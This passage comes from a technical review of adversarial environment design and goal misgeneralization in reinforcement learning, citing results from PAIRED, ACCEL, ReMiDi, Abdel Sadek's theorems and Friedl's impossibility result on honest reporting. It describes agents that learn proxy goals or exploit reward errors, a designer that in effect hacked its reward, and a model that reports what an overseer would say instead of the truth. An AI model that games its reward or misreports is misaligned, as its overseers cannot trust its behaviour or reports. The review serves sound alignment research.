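where $R_Q(h)$ is the average loss of model $h$ on distribution $Q$. Suppose some photographs are so blurred that even the best model gets 40% of them wrong, while the best model for the clear ones gets 1% wrong. Model X gets 40% of the blurred and 30% of the clear photographs wrong, and model Y gets 41% and 2% wrong. The largest loss favours X, by 40% to 41%, although X is poor on clear photographs. The largest regret favours Y, by 1 percentage point to 29. Agarwal and Zhang proved that minimizing the worst-case loss doesn't guarantee a small regret on every distribution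 in the set, and that their method does under suitable conditions.

### PAIRED: a second agent as the yardstick

In most environments, nobody knows the best possible return. Dennis and colleagues estimated it with a second agent. Their algorithm, PAIRED, trains a designer and two agents, the *protagonist*, which is the one that people want to use, and the *antagonist*. It repeats these steps:

1. The designer builds a level. In a maze, it places the agent, the goal and then the walls, one at a time.
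2. Both agents play the level several times.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. It updates the designer and the antagonist to increase this difference, and the protagonist to reduce it.

The designer gains nothing from an impossible level, because both agents score 0. It gains most from the *easiest* level that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. If the antagonist earns 0.9 in a short maze and 0.5 in a long one, and the protagonist fails in both, the designer gains more from the short maze. As the protagonist masters short mazes, the designer has to make harder ones, so the levels form a curriculum.

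If training reaches a point where the protagonist can't improve by changing its policy alone, and the designer and antagonist can't improve even by changing together, the protagonist has a minimax regret policy. Training isn't guaranteed to reach such a point.

Dennis and colleagues tested the agents, without further training, on mazes that people had designed. In a spiral labyrinth, PAIRED's protagonist succeeded in 40% of trials, compared with 10% for training against a designer that minimized return and 0% for domain randomization. In a maze with many dead ends, it succeeded in 18% of trials and the other two in 0%. They also trained a simulated hopper against an opponent that twisted its joints. Once the opponent that minimized return could use its full strength, the hopper's return fell to zero and stayed there. The PAIRED opponent kept the task solvable without a hand-tuned limit on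 its strength.

PAIRED's advantage over domain randomization in the mazes was partly due to its being allowed more walls. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2021), in *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design*, point out that the original randomized mazes had up to 25 wall blocks, whereas PAIRED's designer could place 50. When they gave both methods 50 blocks, domain randomization did better.

### Replaying the levels with the most regret

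Jiang and colleagues also showed that a designer need not learn to build levels at all. Their method, *robust prioritized level replay*, generates levels at random and keeps the useful ones in a buffer, which held 4,000 levels in their maze experiments. Each round works as follows:

1. Decide at random whether to try a new level or replay an old one. Both were equally likely in these experiments.
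2. For a new level, generate it at random and run the policy in it, but don't update the policy.
3. For a replay, draw a level from the buffer, favouring levels with high estimated regret and, to a lesser extent, levels that haven't come up for a while. Run the policy and update it.
4. In either case, estimate the policy's regret in the level. If the buffer is full, a new level gets in only if it scores higher than the stored level with the lowest priority.

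An earlier version of prioritized level replay also updated the policy on the new random levels. Jiang and colleagues proved that this can weaken the guarantee. If a share $p$ of the updates comes from levels that maximize regret and the rest from random levels, the policy's largest regret at equilibrium may exceed the lowest achievable one by up to

$$2(B^+-B^-)(1-p),$$

where $B^+$ and $B^-$ are the highest and lowest possible returns. If returns lie between 0 and 1 and half the updates come from random levels, this limit is 1, which guarantees nothing. It is 0 when the policy learns only from levels that maximize regret, so discarding half of the data improves the guarantee.

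Discarding data also improved the results. The table shows average returns in eight kinds of unfamiliar mazes, after training with up to 25 wall blocks, and on copies of 20 Formula One tracks, after training only on simpler, automatically generated tracks. A complete lap earns close to 1,000.

| Training method | Mazes | Formula One tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Designer that minimizes return | 0.0 | Not tested |
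| Domain randomization | 0.4 | 341 |
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
| PAIRED with level replay | 0.4 | 293 |
| Earlier level replay | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust level replay | 0.6 | 534 |

PAIRED did badly on the tracks because its designer found simple tracks where the antagonist happened to outperform the protagonist. The protagonist learned bad driving behavior from training on them, and eventually it could no longer drive even the original, easier tracks. The designer in effect hacked its own reward, which was supposed to measure regret but measured only the difference in performance between two imperfect agents.

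*Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* (Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) improved PAIRED by rewarding the designer and both agents for keeping their choices varied and by training the agents to imitate each other. The paper reports that, with these changes, PAIRED performed comparably to replay methods on mazes, car racing and a walking task.

### ACCEL: small changes to difficult levels

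Random generation becomes inefficient when there are many parameters, because very few random levels are both difficult and solvable. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced ACCEL, a method that also creates levels by editing existing ones. After the policy has trained on a replayed level, ACCEL makes a few random edits to that level, such as adding or removing a wall. It then runs the policy in the edited level without updating the policy, and stores the level if its estimated regret is high enough. In mazes, the process starts with empty rooms and gradually builds complicated layouts.

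The method assumes that similar levels have similar regret. This is often plausible in a maze, but adding a single wall can make the goal unreachable. The regret estimate then has to keep the edited level out of the buffer.

Parker-Holder and colleagues trained agents on mazes 15 squares wide and tested them on mazes 51 squares wide. Agents trained with ACCEL solved 53% of the larger mazes, those trained with robust level replay solved 25%, and the other methods failed. The successful agents roughly followed the wall on their left, which is certain to work only if all the walls are connected, so they could do much worse in large mazes with detached walls. Their training mazes did include some detached walls, however.

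The next table shows success rates for a simulated two-legged walker. Its training levels varied the stumps, pits and roughness of the ground but never included stairs.

| Test terrain | Robust level replay | ACCEL |
|---|---|---|
| Stumps | 4% | 44% |
| Pits | 20% | 61% |
| Rough ground | 23% | 73% |
| Stairs | 2% | 12% |
| Standard mixture of obstacles | 21% | 65% |
| Extremely difficult combinations | 1% | 12% |

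ACCEL was much better on every terrain, but it still failed on most stairs, which the designer could not build. Training on the hardest stumps and pits helped only a little on stairs.

In a version of the task with more parameters, many of the random levels were too hard to be useful. Parker-Holder and colleagues suspect that agents trained with other methods may have learned to stand still, since they lost 100 points for falling over. Agents trained with ACCEL reached about 75% of the best possible performance, nearly three times as much as those trained with level replay.

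### Misleading estimates of regret

Level replay and ACCEL have no antagonist, so they estimate regret from the policy's own runs and its critic. One common estimate averages how much better a run went than the critic expected, counting only the steps where it went better. Another compares the critic's predictions $V(s_t)$ over the $T$ steps of a run with the highest return the policy has ever had in that level:

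$$\frac1T\sum_{t}\big(R_{\max}-V(s_t)\big).$$

Both estimates depend on the policy sometimes doing well. Suppose a policy always runs past a moved coin. Its highest return in that level is 0, so if the critic never predicts a negative return, the second estimate can't be above 0, even though the true regret is 10. PAIRED can miss the problem too, because an antagonist that has also learned to run to the right scores the same as the protagonist. The argument for regret assumes the better behaviour can be found, but agents with the same proxy goal may not find it.

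Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, checked what these estimates measure. They used a simulated robot that steers around obstacles with a laser scanner, and collected 2,500 levels with success rates spread evenly from 0 to 100%. The second estimate was slightly correlated with the success rate, but neither reliably picked out the levels the policy could solve only some of the time. As a result, the buffers mostly contained levels the policy had already mastered. Averaged over training, the median success rate on levels in the buffer was 98% for level replay with the second estimate and about 100% for ACCEL. The researchers suspect that the critic predicts poorly because the robot sees so little of its surroundings.

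Training worked well when Rutherford and colleagues sampled only solvable levels and scored them by the policy's failure rate, which is close to true regret in this task, so regret itself wasn't the problem. The same score worked badly when unsolvable levels were included, because those levels scored highly.

They therefore proposed a different score, called *learnability*. If the policy succeeds in a level with probability $p$, the score is

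$$p(1-p).$$

The first factor is the policy's chance of producing a success it can learn from, and the second is its room for improvement. The score is highest, at 0.25, when the policy succeeds half the time. By default, the method tries the policy in 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest scores, and trains for 50 updates on a mixture of these and new random levels before repeating the search.

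Rutherford and colleagues compared methods by generating 10,000 solvable levels and finding the ones where each policy did worst. They then reran each policy in its worst levels, so that bad luck in the first runs wouldn't distort the result. In the robot task, most methods had similar average success rates over all the levels, but training on learnability did better in the worst ones. It also did better in the worst mazes. When four robots had to navigate at once, the regret-based methods did no better than domain randomization, and training on learnability did better than all of them.

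Learnability has a serious drawback as a defence against exploits, because it gives low priority to levels where an exploit fails almost every time. Those levels are the strongest evidence of the exploit. If a policy never gets a moved coin, $p=0$ and the level's score is 0, the same as for an impossible level. Even if the policy gets the coin by accident 2% of the time, the score is only about 0.02. A score of 0 may be reasonable for efficient learning, since a policy that never succeeds has no success to reinforce. Learnability in this form also applies only to tasks that either succeed or fail, in environments without randomness.

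Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, returned to regret with a new estimate. It looks for moments when a run was going well and then got worse. At each step $t$, it calculates how promising the run looked after $k$ more steps, counting the rewards received since $t$ and the critic's prediction of what was still to come:

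$$Q_k=\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\gamma^j r_{t+j}+\gamma^kV(s_{t+k}).$$

The estimated regret over the next $n$ steps is the highest of these values minus the last one:

$$\max_{0\le k\le n}Q_k-Q_n.$$

If the values are 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2, the estimate is 0.6, because the agent reached a position from which it could apparently have earned 0.8. The full method averages these estimates over different values of $n$ and over the whole run. An overconfident critic could make an impossible level look promising, so Mead and colleagues set the score to 0 if the policy has never solved the level. When a policy always misses the coin, this rule has the same blind spot as learnability.

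Mead and colleagues also changed how the designer builds levels. A designer that completes a maze before the agent enters it gets a single score for all its choices, including walls that the agent never sees. Their designer instead creates each part of the maze when it comes into the agent's view, so it can assign parts of the score to the choices that probably caused them.

The hardest test added a locked door and a key to the mazes. Few random levels require the key, because the agent can usually walk around the door. Level replay with the older estimates did extremely badly on test mazes that required the key, and learnability also did poorly. Level replay did much better with the new estimate, and the new generator did best. Its lead grew when the training mazes were 17 or 21 squares wide instead of 13. This is encouraging for finding rare levels that expose an exploit, although these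 agents had to learn a missing skill rather than give up a proxy goal. The generator also took about four times as long to train as the replay methods, and it needs to know which part of the level each observation shows.

### When the largest regret cannot shrink

Even with a perfect estimate of regret, the designer can choose the wrong levels. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with two T-shaped mazes that look identical to the agent. The goal is at the left end of the first maze and the right end of the second. The agent earns 1 for reaching the goal and −1 for reaching the other end. If it goes left with probability $q$, its regret is $2-2q$ in the first maze and $2q$ in the second. The larger regret is smallest at $q = 1/2$, where both equal 1.

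If the designer can also build ordinary mazes where the agent earns between 0 and 0.9, regret in those mazes can't exceed 0.9, even for an agent that always fails. Once the agent has learned to guess in the T-shaped mazes, a designer that maximizes regret will keep choosing them, although the agent has nothing left to learn there. The agent may never learn to solve the ordinary mazes, and its policy would still satisfy minimax regret.

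The same problem could let an exploit survive training. In the earlier coin example, the maximum regret was 10 for running right and 0.2 for seeking the coin. If the set also contains an environment with an unavoidable guess that gives both policies a regret of 12, their maximum regrets are equal, and minimax regret no longer gives a reason to choose the policy that seeks the coin.

Beukman and colleagues' remedy, *ReMiDi*, trains in several rounds:

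1. Train the policy and a designer on regret as usual, for a fixed number of steps.
2. Set aside the levels that the designer chose, and exclude levels that the agent can't distinguish from them.
3. Train with a new designer on the remaining levels, changing the policy only in situations that could not have arisen in the levels set aside.
4. Repeat, for example four times.

If every round reaches an equilibrium, the policy keeps its original limit on the largest regret, and each new round lowers the worst regret among the remaining levels or leaves it unchanged. In the coin example, the first round would deal with the unavoidable guess, and a later round could still teach the policy to seek the coin if the agent can distinguish the two kinds of level.

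One test was a game with 64 levers, one of them correct. The designer could reveal the correct lever, making the reward 1 for a right choice and −1 for a wrong one, or hide it, making the rewards 10 and −10. Guessing at random has a regret of about 19.7 when the correct lever is hidden, while regret can't exceed 2 when it is visible. Robust level replay, using exact regret, therefore trained almost entirely on games with the correct lever hidden, and its agent guessed at random even when it could see the correct lever. ReMiDi's agent did equally well when the correct lever was hidden and always chose it when it was visible.

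Beukman and colleagues also trained simulated robots on a mixture of walking tasks and guessing tasks with high stakes, then measured how well they walked without disturbances:

| Robot | Designer that minimizes return | Robust level replay | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −49 | −50 | 257 |
| Half-cheetah | −16 | −19 | 321 |
| Hopper | 86 | 67 | 193 |
| Walker | 148 | 126 | 344 |

Beukman and colleagues designed these tests to produce the problem, and they note that it has not been serious in many earlier benchmarks. Sometimes one policy can do well in every level, and inaccurate regret estimates can also keep the designer from settling on levels where the policy can't improve further. The problem may get worse as estimates improve and tasks involve more hidden information. ReMiDi also has to know whether a situation could have arisen in an earlier level. The researchers could compute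 this exactly in their tests, but doing so would be difficult in a complicated environment.

### Environments written by language models

The designers described so far choose values for parameters that people have listed in advance. Sygkounas, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *COvolve*, instead had a language model, GPT-5.2, write both the environments and the policies as Python programs. Starting from a simple environment, COvolve repeats four steps:

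1. The language model writes several variations of the current policy for the newest environment, and the algorithm keeps the one with the highest success rate.
2. The algorithm tests every policy so far in every environment so far, over 100 episodes for each pair.
3. It calculates the mixture of policies with the highest success rate in its worst environment. At the start of each episode, the agent draws one policy from this mixture.
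4. The language model writes several variations of the current environment, and the algorithm keeps the one where the mixture succeeds least often.

Suppose one policy succeeds 90% of the time in environment A and 30% in B, and another succeeds 20% of the time in A and 80% in B. The first guarantees a success rate of only 30%, and the second only 20%. Choosing between them at random with equal probability gives 55% in both environments. Sygkounas and colleagues tested the method on mazes, two-dimensional navigation and simulated city driving. They report that the environments became steadily more complex, and that the agent needed the mixture to avoid forgetting how to handle earlier ones.

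COvolve selects environments by minimum return, so it has the old problem of impossible levels. An environment that no policy can solve has a success rate of 0 and would always be selected. In the mazes, Sygkounas and colleagues rely on handwritten checks to reject such environments, and they suggest that selecting by regret might work better.

A language model can add obstacles that nobody thought to make adjustable, which might expose exploits that a fixed list of parameters would miss. The policies are also readable code, so people may be able to spot an exploit. But COvolve still selects policies by their measured success rate. If a mistake in an environment's program counts a failed run as a success, the first step will favour a policy that exploits it.

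## Whether the learned goal generalizes

Most tests of environment design measure whether a policy stays competent in unfamiliar levels. Solving a larger maze shows that an agent can navigate, but it reveals little about the agent's goal unless the intended goal and a likely proxy call for different routes. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied cases where the two goals conflict. They proved which policies can result from near-optimal training when the objective is the average return, the largest regret or the lowest return. They then trained agents in mazes where pursuing a proxy goal worked nearly all the time.

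### Levels that separate two goals

In the main example, a mouse earns a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese, or slightly less if it takes longer. The cheese is in the top left corner in nearly all training levels, so "go to the corner" is a proxy goal.

A level is *non-distinguishing* if every policy that is optimal for the proxy is also optimal for the intended goal. Any maze with the cheese in the corner is non-distinguishing, because the shortest path to the corner is also the shortest path to the cheese. A level is *$C$-distinguishing* if at least one policy that is optimal for the proxy earns a return under the intended goal that is more than $C$ below the best possible. If the cheese is somewhere else within reach, a policy that is optimal for the proxy can go to the corner, stay there and earn nothing under the intended goal. If walls block off the cheese, every policy earns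 0, so the level provides no evidence against the proxy.

The definition requires only one such policy because others that pursue the proxy may do well by luck, for example by passing the cheese on the way to the corner. Pursuing the proxy in a distinguishing level can therefore reduce return, but doesn't always.

Let $\alpha$ be the share of distinguishing levels in training and $\beta$ their share in deployment. A proxy goal is most likely to survive training when $\alpha$ is close to 0, and it does the most damage when $\beta$ is close to 1. The designer doesn't have to know what the proxy is or which levels are distinguishing.

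### What near-optimal training allows

Training rarely finds the best policy, so the first two theorems cover any policy whose score on the training objective is within $\varepsilon$ of the best. Returns lie between 0 and 1, and the policy can see the whole level.

For the average return, the result is negative. If $\alpha\le\varepsilon$, some policy is within $\varepsilon$ of the best average in training, yet in deployment it pursues the proxy perfectly and falls short of the best intended return by more than $\beta C$. The proof constructs this policy. In each distinguishing level, it follows a proxy-optimal route that loses more than $C$. In every other level, it follows any proxy-optimal route, which by definition is also optimal for the intended goal. It can therefore lose at most 1 in a share $\alpha$ of the training levels:

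$$V(\pi,\Lambda_{\text{train}})\ \ge\ \max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\Lambda_{\text{train}})-\alpha.$$

If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training levels, a policy that ignores the cheese in those levels may still get an average reward within 0.01 of the best possible.

Rare levels still have some effect on the average. If distinguishing levels make up a fraction $\alpha$ of training, a policy that loses more than $C$ in every one of them has an average shortfall of more than $\alpha C$. Training therefore rules out such a policy if it gets within $\alpha C$ of the best average. With $\alpha$ at 0.001% and $C$ at 0.5, it would have to get within 0.000005.

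For regret, the result is positive. Because the policy can see the level, a single policy can be optimal in every level, and the lowest possible maximum regret is 0. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of this minimum has a regret of at most $\varepsilon$ in each level, and therefore in any mixture of levels. It follows that

$$V(\pi,\Lambda)\ \ge\ \max_{\pi'}V(\pi',\Lambda)-\varepsilon\quad\text{for every distribution }\Lambda\text{ over the levels in }\Theta.$$

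The share of distinguishing levels doesn't appear in this bound. If the adversary finds only levels whose regret is within $\delta$ of the largest, the bound loosens to $\varepsilon+\delta$. Conversely, any policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best return on every distribution is within $\varepsilon$ of minimax regret. The older guarantee for environment design, which Mead and colleagues restate, requires an exact equilibrium and certain conditions on the rewards, but this one requires neither.

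The two theorems use the same $\varepsilon$, but it is much harder to achieve for regret. Many training runs get within 0.01 of the best average. To get within 0.01 in the worst level, the adversary first has to find that level, so the guarantee's usefulness depends on how well the adversary can do this.

Maximin return has a different weakness, which is that one level with a low maximum return can make poor policies optimal. Let $m$ be the maximum return in the level where that maximum is lowest. No policy can guarantee more than $m$, so every policy that earns at least $m$ in every level is a maximin policy, even if it could earn much more in the other levels. If the cheese is unreachable in even one level, $m$ is 0 and every policy qualifies, including one that always goes to the corner.

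This matters more when $m$ is low. In these mazes, any cheese the mouse can reach is at most 128 steps away, and each step of delay multiplies the reward by 0.999. Without the unsolvable levels, $m$ would be at least $0.999^{127}\approx0.88$, so a maximin policy would have to get the cheese at least 88% of the time in every level. Removing unsolvable levels helps less when the best return varies widely between levels. If some levels have one chest worth opening and others have three, a maximin policy may stop after the first chest in every level.

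### Tests in three grid worlds

Abdel Sadek and colleagues built three worlds on a grid of 13 by 13 squares with random walls:

| World | Usual training level | Distinguishing level | Proxy goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese in the corner | Cheese in the top left corner | Cheese anywhere | Go to the corner |
| Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish in the same place | Cheese and dish in separate places | Go to the dish |
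| Keys and chests | 3 keys and 10 chests | 10 keys and 3 chests | Collect keys for their own sake |

In the second world, reaching the dish ends the episode, so the mouse can't go on to the cheese. In the third, opening a chest gives a reward of 1 and uses up a key. Picking up every key makes sense when keys are scarce, but it wastes time when there are ten keys and only three chests.

The researchers trained agents with domain randomization, robust level replay and ACCEL, then tested them on distinguishing levels. Such levels made up 0.001% to 10% of training, with 0% and 100% for comparison. The last two methods are regret-based, and each used either estimated or exact regret. Estimated regret was the highest return ever recorded in a level minus the policy's current average there. Exact regret instead used the true best return, which a program calculated by solving each maze, an approach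 feasible only in small worlds. For keys and chests, the program compared 21,600 possible orders of collection.

Domain randomization needed distinguishing levels to make up about 10% of training in the first and third worlds and about 1% in the second. The agents were still competent, since they did well in the usual levels, and in distinguishing levels they reached the corner or the dish, or carried more keys than they could use.

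The regret-based methods usually needed far fewer distinguishing levels. With cheese in the corner, all of them generalized correctly when 1% of levels were distinguishing, and some did at lower shares. ACCEL with exact regret generalized correctly in all three worlds at every positive share, down to 0.001%. The published settings imply that a run with domain randomization in the first two worlds draws about 1.6 million levels, so at 0.001% only about 16 are distinguishing. ACCEL draws about as many new levels, but when it finds a distinguishing one it can fill its buffer with variations with different walls and starting positions. Level replay can only repeat the levels it has drawn, and it was the least robust of the regret-based methods overall when it used estimated regret.

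The regret-based methods took roughly twice as long to train as domain randomization. A run in either cheese world took about 80 minutes on one graphics processor, compared with 40 minutes for domain randomization.

### When the estimate misleads the adversary

ACCEL with estimated regret did worse than domain randomization in the keys and chests world. Like the estimates in the previous section, this regret estimate depends on occasional success. When a level has ten chests, a half-trained mouse sometimes opens several by luck, which sets a high record score and shows how much better it could do. With three chests, this rarely happens, so the record stays low and the level appears to have little regret. The adversary therefore failed to favour distinguishing levels, although it did favour them in every other combination of world and estimate. ACCEL's performance dropped more than level replay's,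 presumably because ACCEL also generated more of the wrong levels.

ACCEL's performance also depended on which edits it could make. In the main experiments, an edit could not turn a common level into a distinguishing one. When the researchers let edits move the cheese anywhere or switch the numbers of keys and chests, ACCEL prevented misgeneralization even with no distinguishing levels in the original training distribution. When each edited level had only the same small chance of being distinguishing as a level from the original distribution, ACCEL did worse than in the main experiments, because editing a distinguishing level usually turned it into a common one.

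The results for maximin return are harder to interpret. In the first and third worlds, the researchers had the adversaries look for levels with low return instead of high regret. In the cheese-in-the-corner world, about 80% of the levels in the buffer were unsolvable for most training mixtures, compared with about 18% of the usual random levels. Even when all training levels came from the generator for distinguishing levels, where about 7% are unsolvable, about 50% of the levels in the buffer were unsolvable. The agents also did badly in the usual levels, so they had failed to learn the task at all. The experiment therefore shows that maximin training failed, but it doesn't show a competent maximin policy pursuing a proxy. Testing whether one would do so requires removing the unsolvable levels first. Even then, the adversary might choose solvable levels where the policy never earns a reward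 and so has nothing to learn from. Abdel Sadek and colleagues suspect this was the main problem.

### Longer training and remaining blind spots

Domain randomization should improve with longer training, since a smaller training error rules out more proxy policies, but it improved only slightly. In the dish world, when distinguishing levels made up 0.1% of the training levels, it gradually stopped misgeneralizing as training continued past the usual 200 million steps. Longer training helped less when that share was lower. Even after 1.5 billion steps, domain randomization was less robust than most of the regret-based methods were after 200 million.

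The form of the input also affected the result. The agents' input normally showed the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once, which made the dish easier to learn. When it showed each position once, all the methods, including domain randomization, were fairly robust even if only a small share of levels distinguished the two goals. Adding copies of the dish's position made domain randomization much more likely to misgeneralize but hardly affected the regret-based methods. So when distinguishing levels are rare, ordinary training may produce the right goal if that goal is easier to learn, while the regret-based methods depended less on which goal was easier.

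A good average in the test could still hide failures. Abdel Sadek and colleagues took one trained agent for each combination of method and share of distinguishing levels in training, and tested it in 122 copies of a maze that differed only in the position of the cheese. Agents from the more advanced methods, or trained with more distinguishing levels, reached the cheese in more positions. But some of them still failed at particular positions. These agents have high regret in those levels, so their training had not reached a minimax regret policy.

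In another experiment, the distinguishing levels in training had the cheese only within a square around the corner, while in testing it could be anywhere in the maze. Domain randomization did badly for every size of the square, but some regret-based agents still generalized correctly. Their success is encouraging because the theorem gives no guarantee for positions that the training set leaves out.

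### What the guarantee depends on

The regret theorem requires that training can reach distinguishing levels. In the experiments with different edits, the result at a share of 0% depended on whether the edits could create such levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that simulators and learned world models can already produce a wide range of situations. They concede that if every level available before deployment is non-distinguishing, another approach may be necessary, such as having the agent ask an expert for help in unfamiliar situations.

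The reward must also be correct in the levels that distinguish the intended goal from the proxy. If the mouse were mistakenly rewarded for reaching the corner in those levels, the adversary would search for levels where the policy earned too little of that reward, and training would reinforce the proxy goal.

Finally, the theorem assumes that the policy can see which level it is in. Otherwise, some regret may be unavoidable, and the policy's return in deployment is guaranteed only to be within $\varepsilon+g$ of the best, where

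$$g=\min_\pi\max_{\Lambda}\text{regret}(\pi,\Lambda)\;-\;\min_\pi\text{regret}(\pi,\Lambda_{\text{deploy}}).$$

Suppose the training set includes a pair like the T-shaped mazes described earlier, where the mouse can only guess which end has the cheese. If returns range from 0 to 1, every policy then has a maximum regret of at least about 0.5. If the cheese is always visible in deployment, the lowest possible regret there is 0, and $g$ is about 0.5. A policy that ignores moved cheese almost half the time would satisfy the objective. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that a refinement like Beukman and colleagues' ReMiDi can address this. The problem didn't arise in their own worlds because the agents could see everything.

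Even when all these conditions hold, the theorem guarantees only a high return on levels in the set, and implies nothing about what the policy represents internally. This is clear from the proof, which combines a separate optimal policy for each level into one that is optimal on all of them. For example, one policy with zero regret might seek cheese in general, while another might go to the corner by default, with an exception for every training maze where the cheese is elsewhere. Both would perform equally well in every maze in the set, but the second might go to the corner in a larger maze.

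Whether the learned goal generalizes matters more as systems become more capable, because a competent system with the wrong goal can do more damage than an incompetent one. Abdel Sadek and colleagues are still optimistic, because greater capability should also produce adversaries that are better at finding or building rare levels with high regret. That argument is plausible for levels that the adversary can build and that the reward scores correctly, but a better adversary would not make up for a kind of level that it cannot build.

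### Why the proxy often comes first

The theorem about average return proves that a policy with a proxy goal can be nearly optimal. It doesn't predict that training will find that policy instead of the intended one. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, offer one explanation of why it might. They analyse an idealized learner that balances a policy's regret against its complexity. After $n$ samples of experience, it roughly favours the policy with the lowest value of

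$$n\times\text{regret}+\lambda\log n,$$

where $\lambda$ measures the policy's complexity by how precisely the network's parameters must be set. Early in training, $n$ is small and simple policies win despite their regret. More complex policies take over later.

Suppose a proxy policy has an average regret of 0.01 and a complexity of 10, while the intended policy has a regret of 0 and a complexity of 20. The learner then switches to the intended policy after about 9,100 samples. If distinguishing levels are a tenth as common, the proxy's regret is 0.001 and the switch takes about 117,000 samples. If there are no distinguishing levels, the learner never switches. An adversary that showed the learner more of these levels would raise the proxy's regret and make the switch happen sooner.

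Elliott and colleagues observed such stages in a small grid world. The cheese was in the top left corner in about a third of episodes, and in the other episodes it was equally likely to be anywhere. At first, the agent moved up and left with equal probability. It then headed reliably for the top left region, passing through the cheese if possible, and only later went straight to the cheese. Regret fell sharply at each transition while estimated complexity rose. The theory describes an idealized learner rather than the actual training algorithm, so the experiment supports it as a partial model.

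### Goals that outlast the training that taught them

If a policy learns a proxy first, later training may not remove it. Brown and Young's maze agents had fairly coherent preferences among objects outside training. Most of the agents were trained for 3 million steps to reach one coloured shape, then for another 3 million to reach a second. These agents kept preferring features of the first object, even features the second object lacked. For example, an agent that had learned to seek a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses.

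When agents trained on two objects in turn that shared a feature, they valued the shared feature more and learned less about the second object's new feature. An agent trained on one red shape and then on a red cross valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on a red cross. Reversing the order of training could therefore change an agent's final preferences considerably.

Brown and Young explain this with a simple model in which an object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises the value of the current goal until it reaches a target. Suppose the target is 1.4 and all features are equally easy to learn. Their model then gives these values:

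| Feature | After training on a red diamond | After further training on a red cross |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 0.70 | 1.05 |
| Diamond | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Cross | 0 | 0.35 |

The red cross starts the second stage with a value of 0.70 because it is red. It needs only another 0.70 to reach the target, and its color and shape each gain 0.35. Nothing lowers the value of diamonds, so the agent would still prefer a blue diamond to a blue cross.

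The full model allows features to differ in how easily an agent learns them and to affect one another. In 87.7% of clear cases across 298 agents, it correctly predicted from training history alone which of two objects an agent would reach more often. A version that considered only the last stage of training was right in 77.3% of cases. A version that ignored the order of the stages was right in 87.1%, so the order explains only a small part of the agents' preferences overall.

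In the same model, training does lower the value of an object if the object is present as a distractor while the agent learns to reach something else. Distinguishing levels create this situation, since the mouse can go to either the corner or the cheese and only reaching the cheese is rewarded. This suggests that later training should include situations where the old proxy competes with the intended goal, and that including them from the start may be better. However, Brown and Young did not test worst-case training, and they used one network architecture, small mazes and a single run for each training history.

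### Training that fits two goals equally well

A worst-case objective can give more weight to a rare level that distinguishes the intended goal from another, but sometimes no such level exists. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, call a training environment *ambiguous* between two goals if both goals have the same optimal policies under every training distribution. They prove that if a training method may produce any agent that is optimal on those distributions, it may produce one that pursues the wrong goal elsewhere. An agent that pursues the wrong goal is also optimal throughout training, so a method that considers only training performance can't rule it out.

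Two policies that are optimal in every training environment have the same average return, the same minimum return and zero regret, so switching between these objectives doesn't favor one policy over the other. More training or a better adversary wouldn't either, if the adversary can use only those environments.

Friedl and colleagues apply the result to getting an AI system to report honestly what it believes. In one of their examples, an agent learns to judge whether code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label in training is right, the agent may learn to predict either whether the code is correct or what the engineer would say. Both goals lead to the same answers until the agent sees code with a flaw too subtle for the engineer to notice. From this they derive their main theorem, that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour is guaranteed to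 produce an honest agent.

The theorem shows that the wrong goal is possible, but it doesn't estimate how likely that is. It also assumes that the method does not favour any of the agents that perform optimally in training over the others. Real training does favour some agents. For example, it tends towards simpler policies, which could make either goal more likely. Developers could also use information other than behaviour, and Friedl and colleagues suggest feedback from tools that examine a model's internal workings.

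In the code example, developers could also remove some of the ambiguity by planting subtle bugs. They would know the right label even if the engineer missed the bug, so these examples would be distinguishing environments with a correct reward. This would work only for kinds of bugs that developers know how to plant.

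## Flaws that no training environment varies

Worst-case training discourages an exploit only if the exploit does worse in some environments than in others. Suppose an error in the scoring rule gives a policy the same bonus $b$ in every environment. The policy's lowest return then rises by the full bonus, just as its average does:

$$\min_{\theta\in\Theta}\big[V(\pi,\theta)+b\big]=b+\min_{\theta\in\Theta}V(\pi,\theta)$$

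For example, suppose one policy does the intended task and earns 7 in one environment and 9 in another. A second policy does the task badly, earning only 2 and 5, but gains a bonus of 6 in each environment by exploiting the reward error. Its measured returns are 8 and 11, so it has the higher minimum. If no other policy scores better, it also has zero regret, while the first policy has a maximum regret of 2. Minimax regret would then favour the exploit, which is why the regret theorem for goal misgeneralization assumes a correct reward.

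An incidental feature that is equally useful in every environment survives for the same reason. In response, researchers have tried varying more features and varying the reward itself.

### Two incidental features in one image

Most tests of group DRO and similar methods involve a single known incidental feature, often called a *shortcut*. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2023) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset with two. The model has to tell city cars, such as sedans, from country cars, such as trucks. Each image shows a car pasted onto a background, such as an alley or a forest road, with an object beside it, such as a fire hydrant or a cow. In training, the background and the object each matched the car 95% of the time, independently of each other, so both matched in 90.25% of images and neither in 0.25%.

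The table shows how many percentage points accuracy fell below the average for the training mixture when the background, the object or both were unusual.

| Method | Features labelled in training | Unusual background | Unusual object | Both unusual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | None | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO | Both | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Group DRO | Background | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
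| Group DRO | Object | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Just Train Twice, first model trained for one pass | None | 8.1 | 13.3 | 40.1 |
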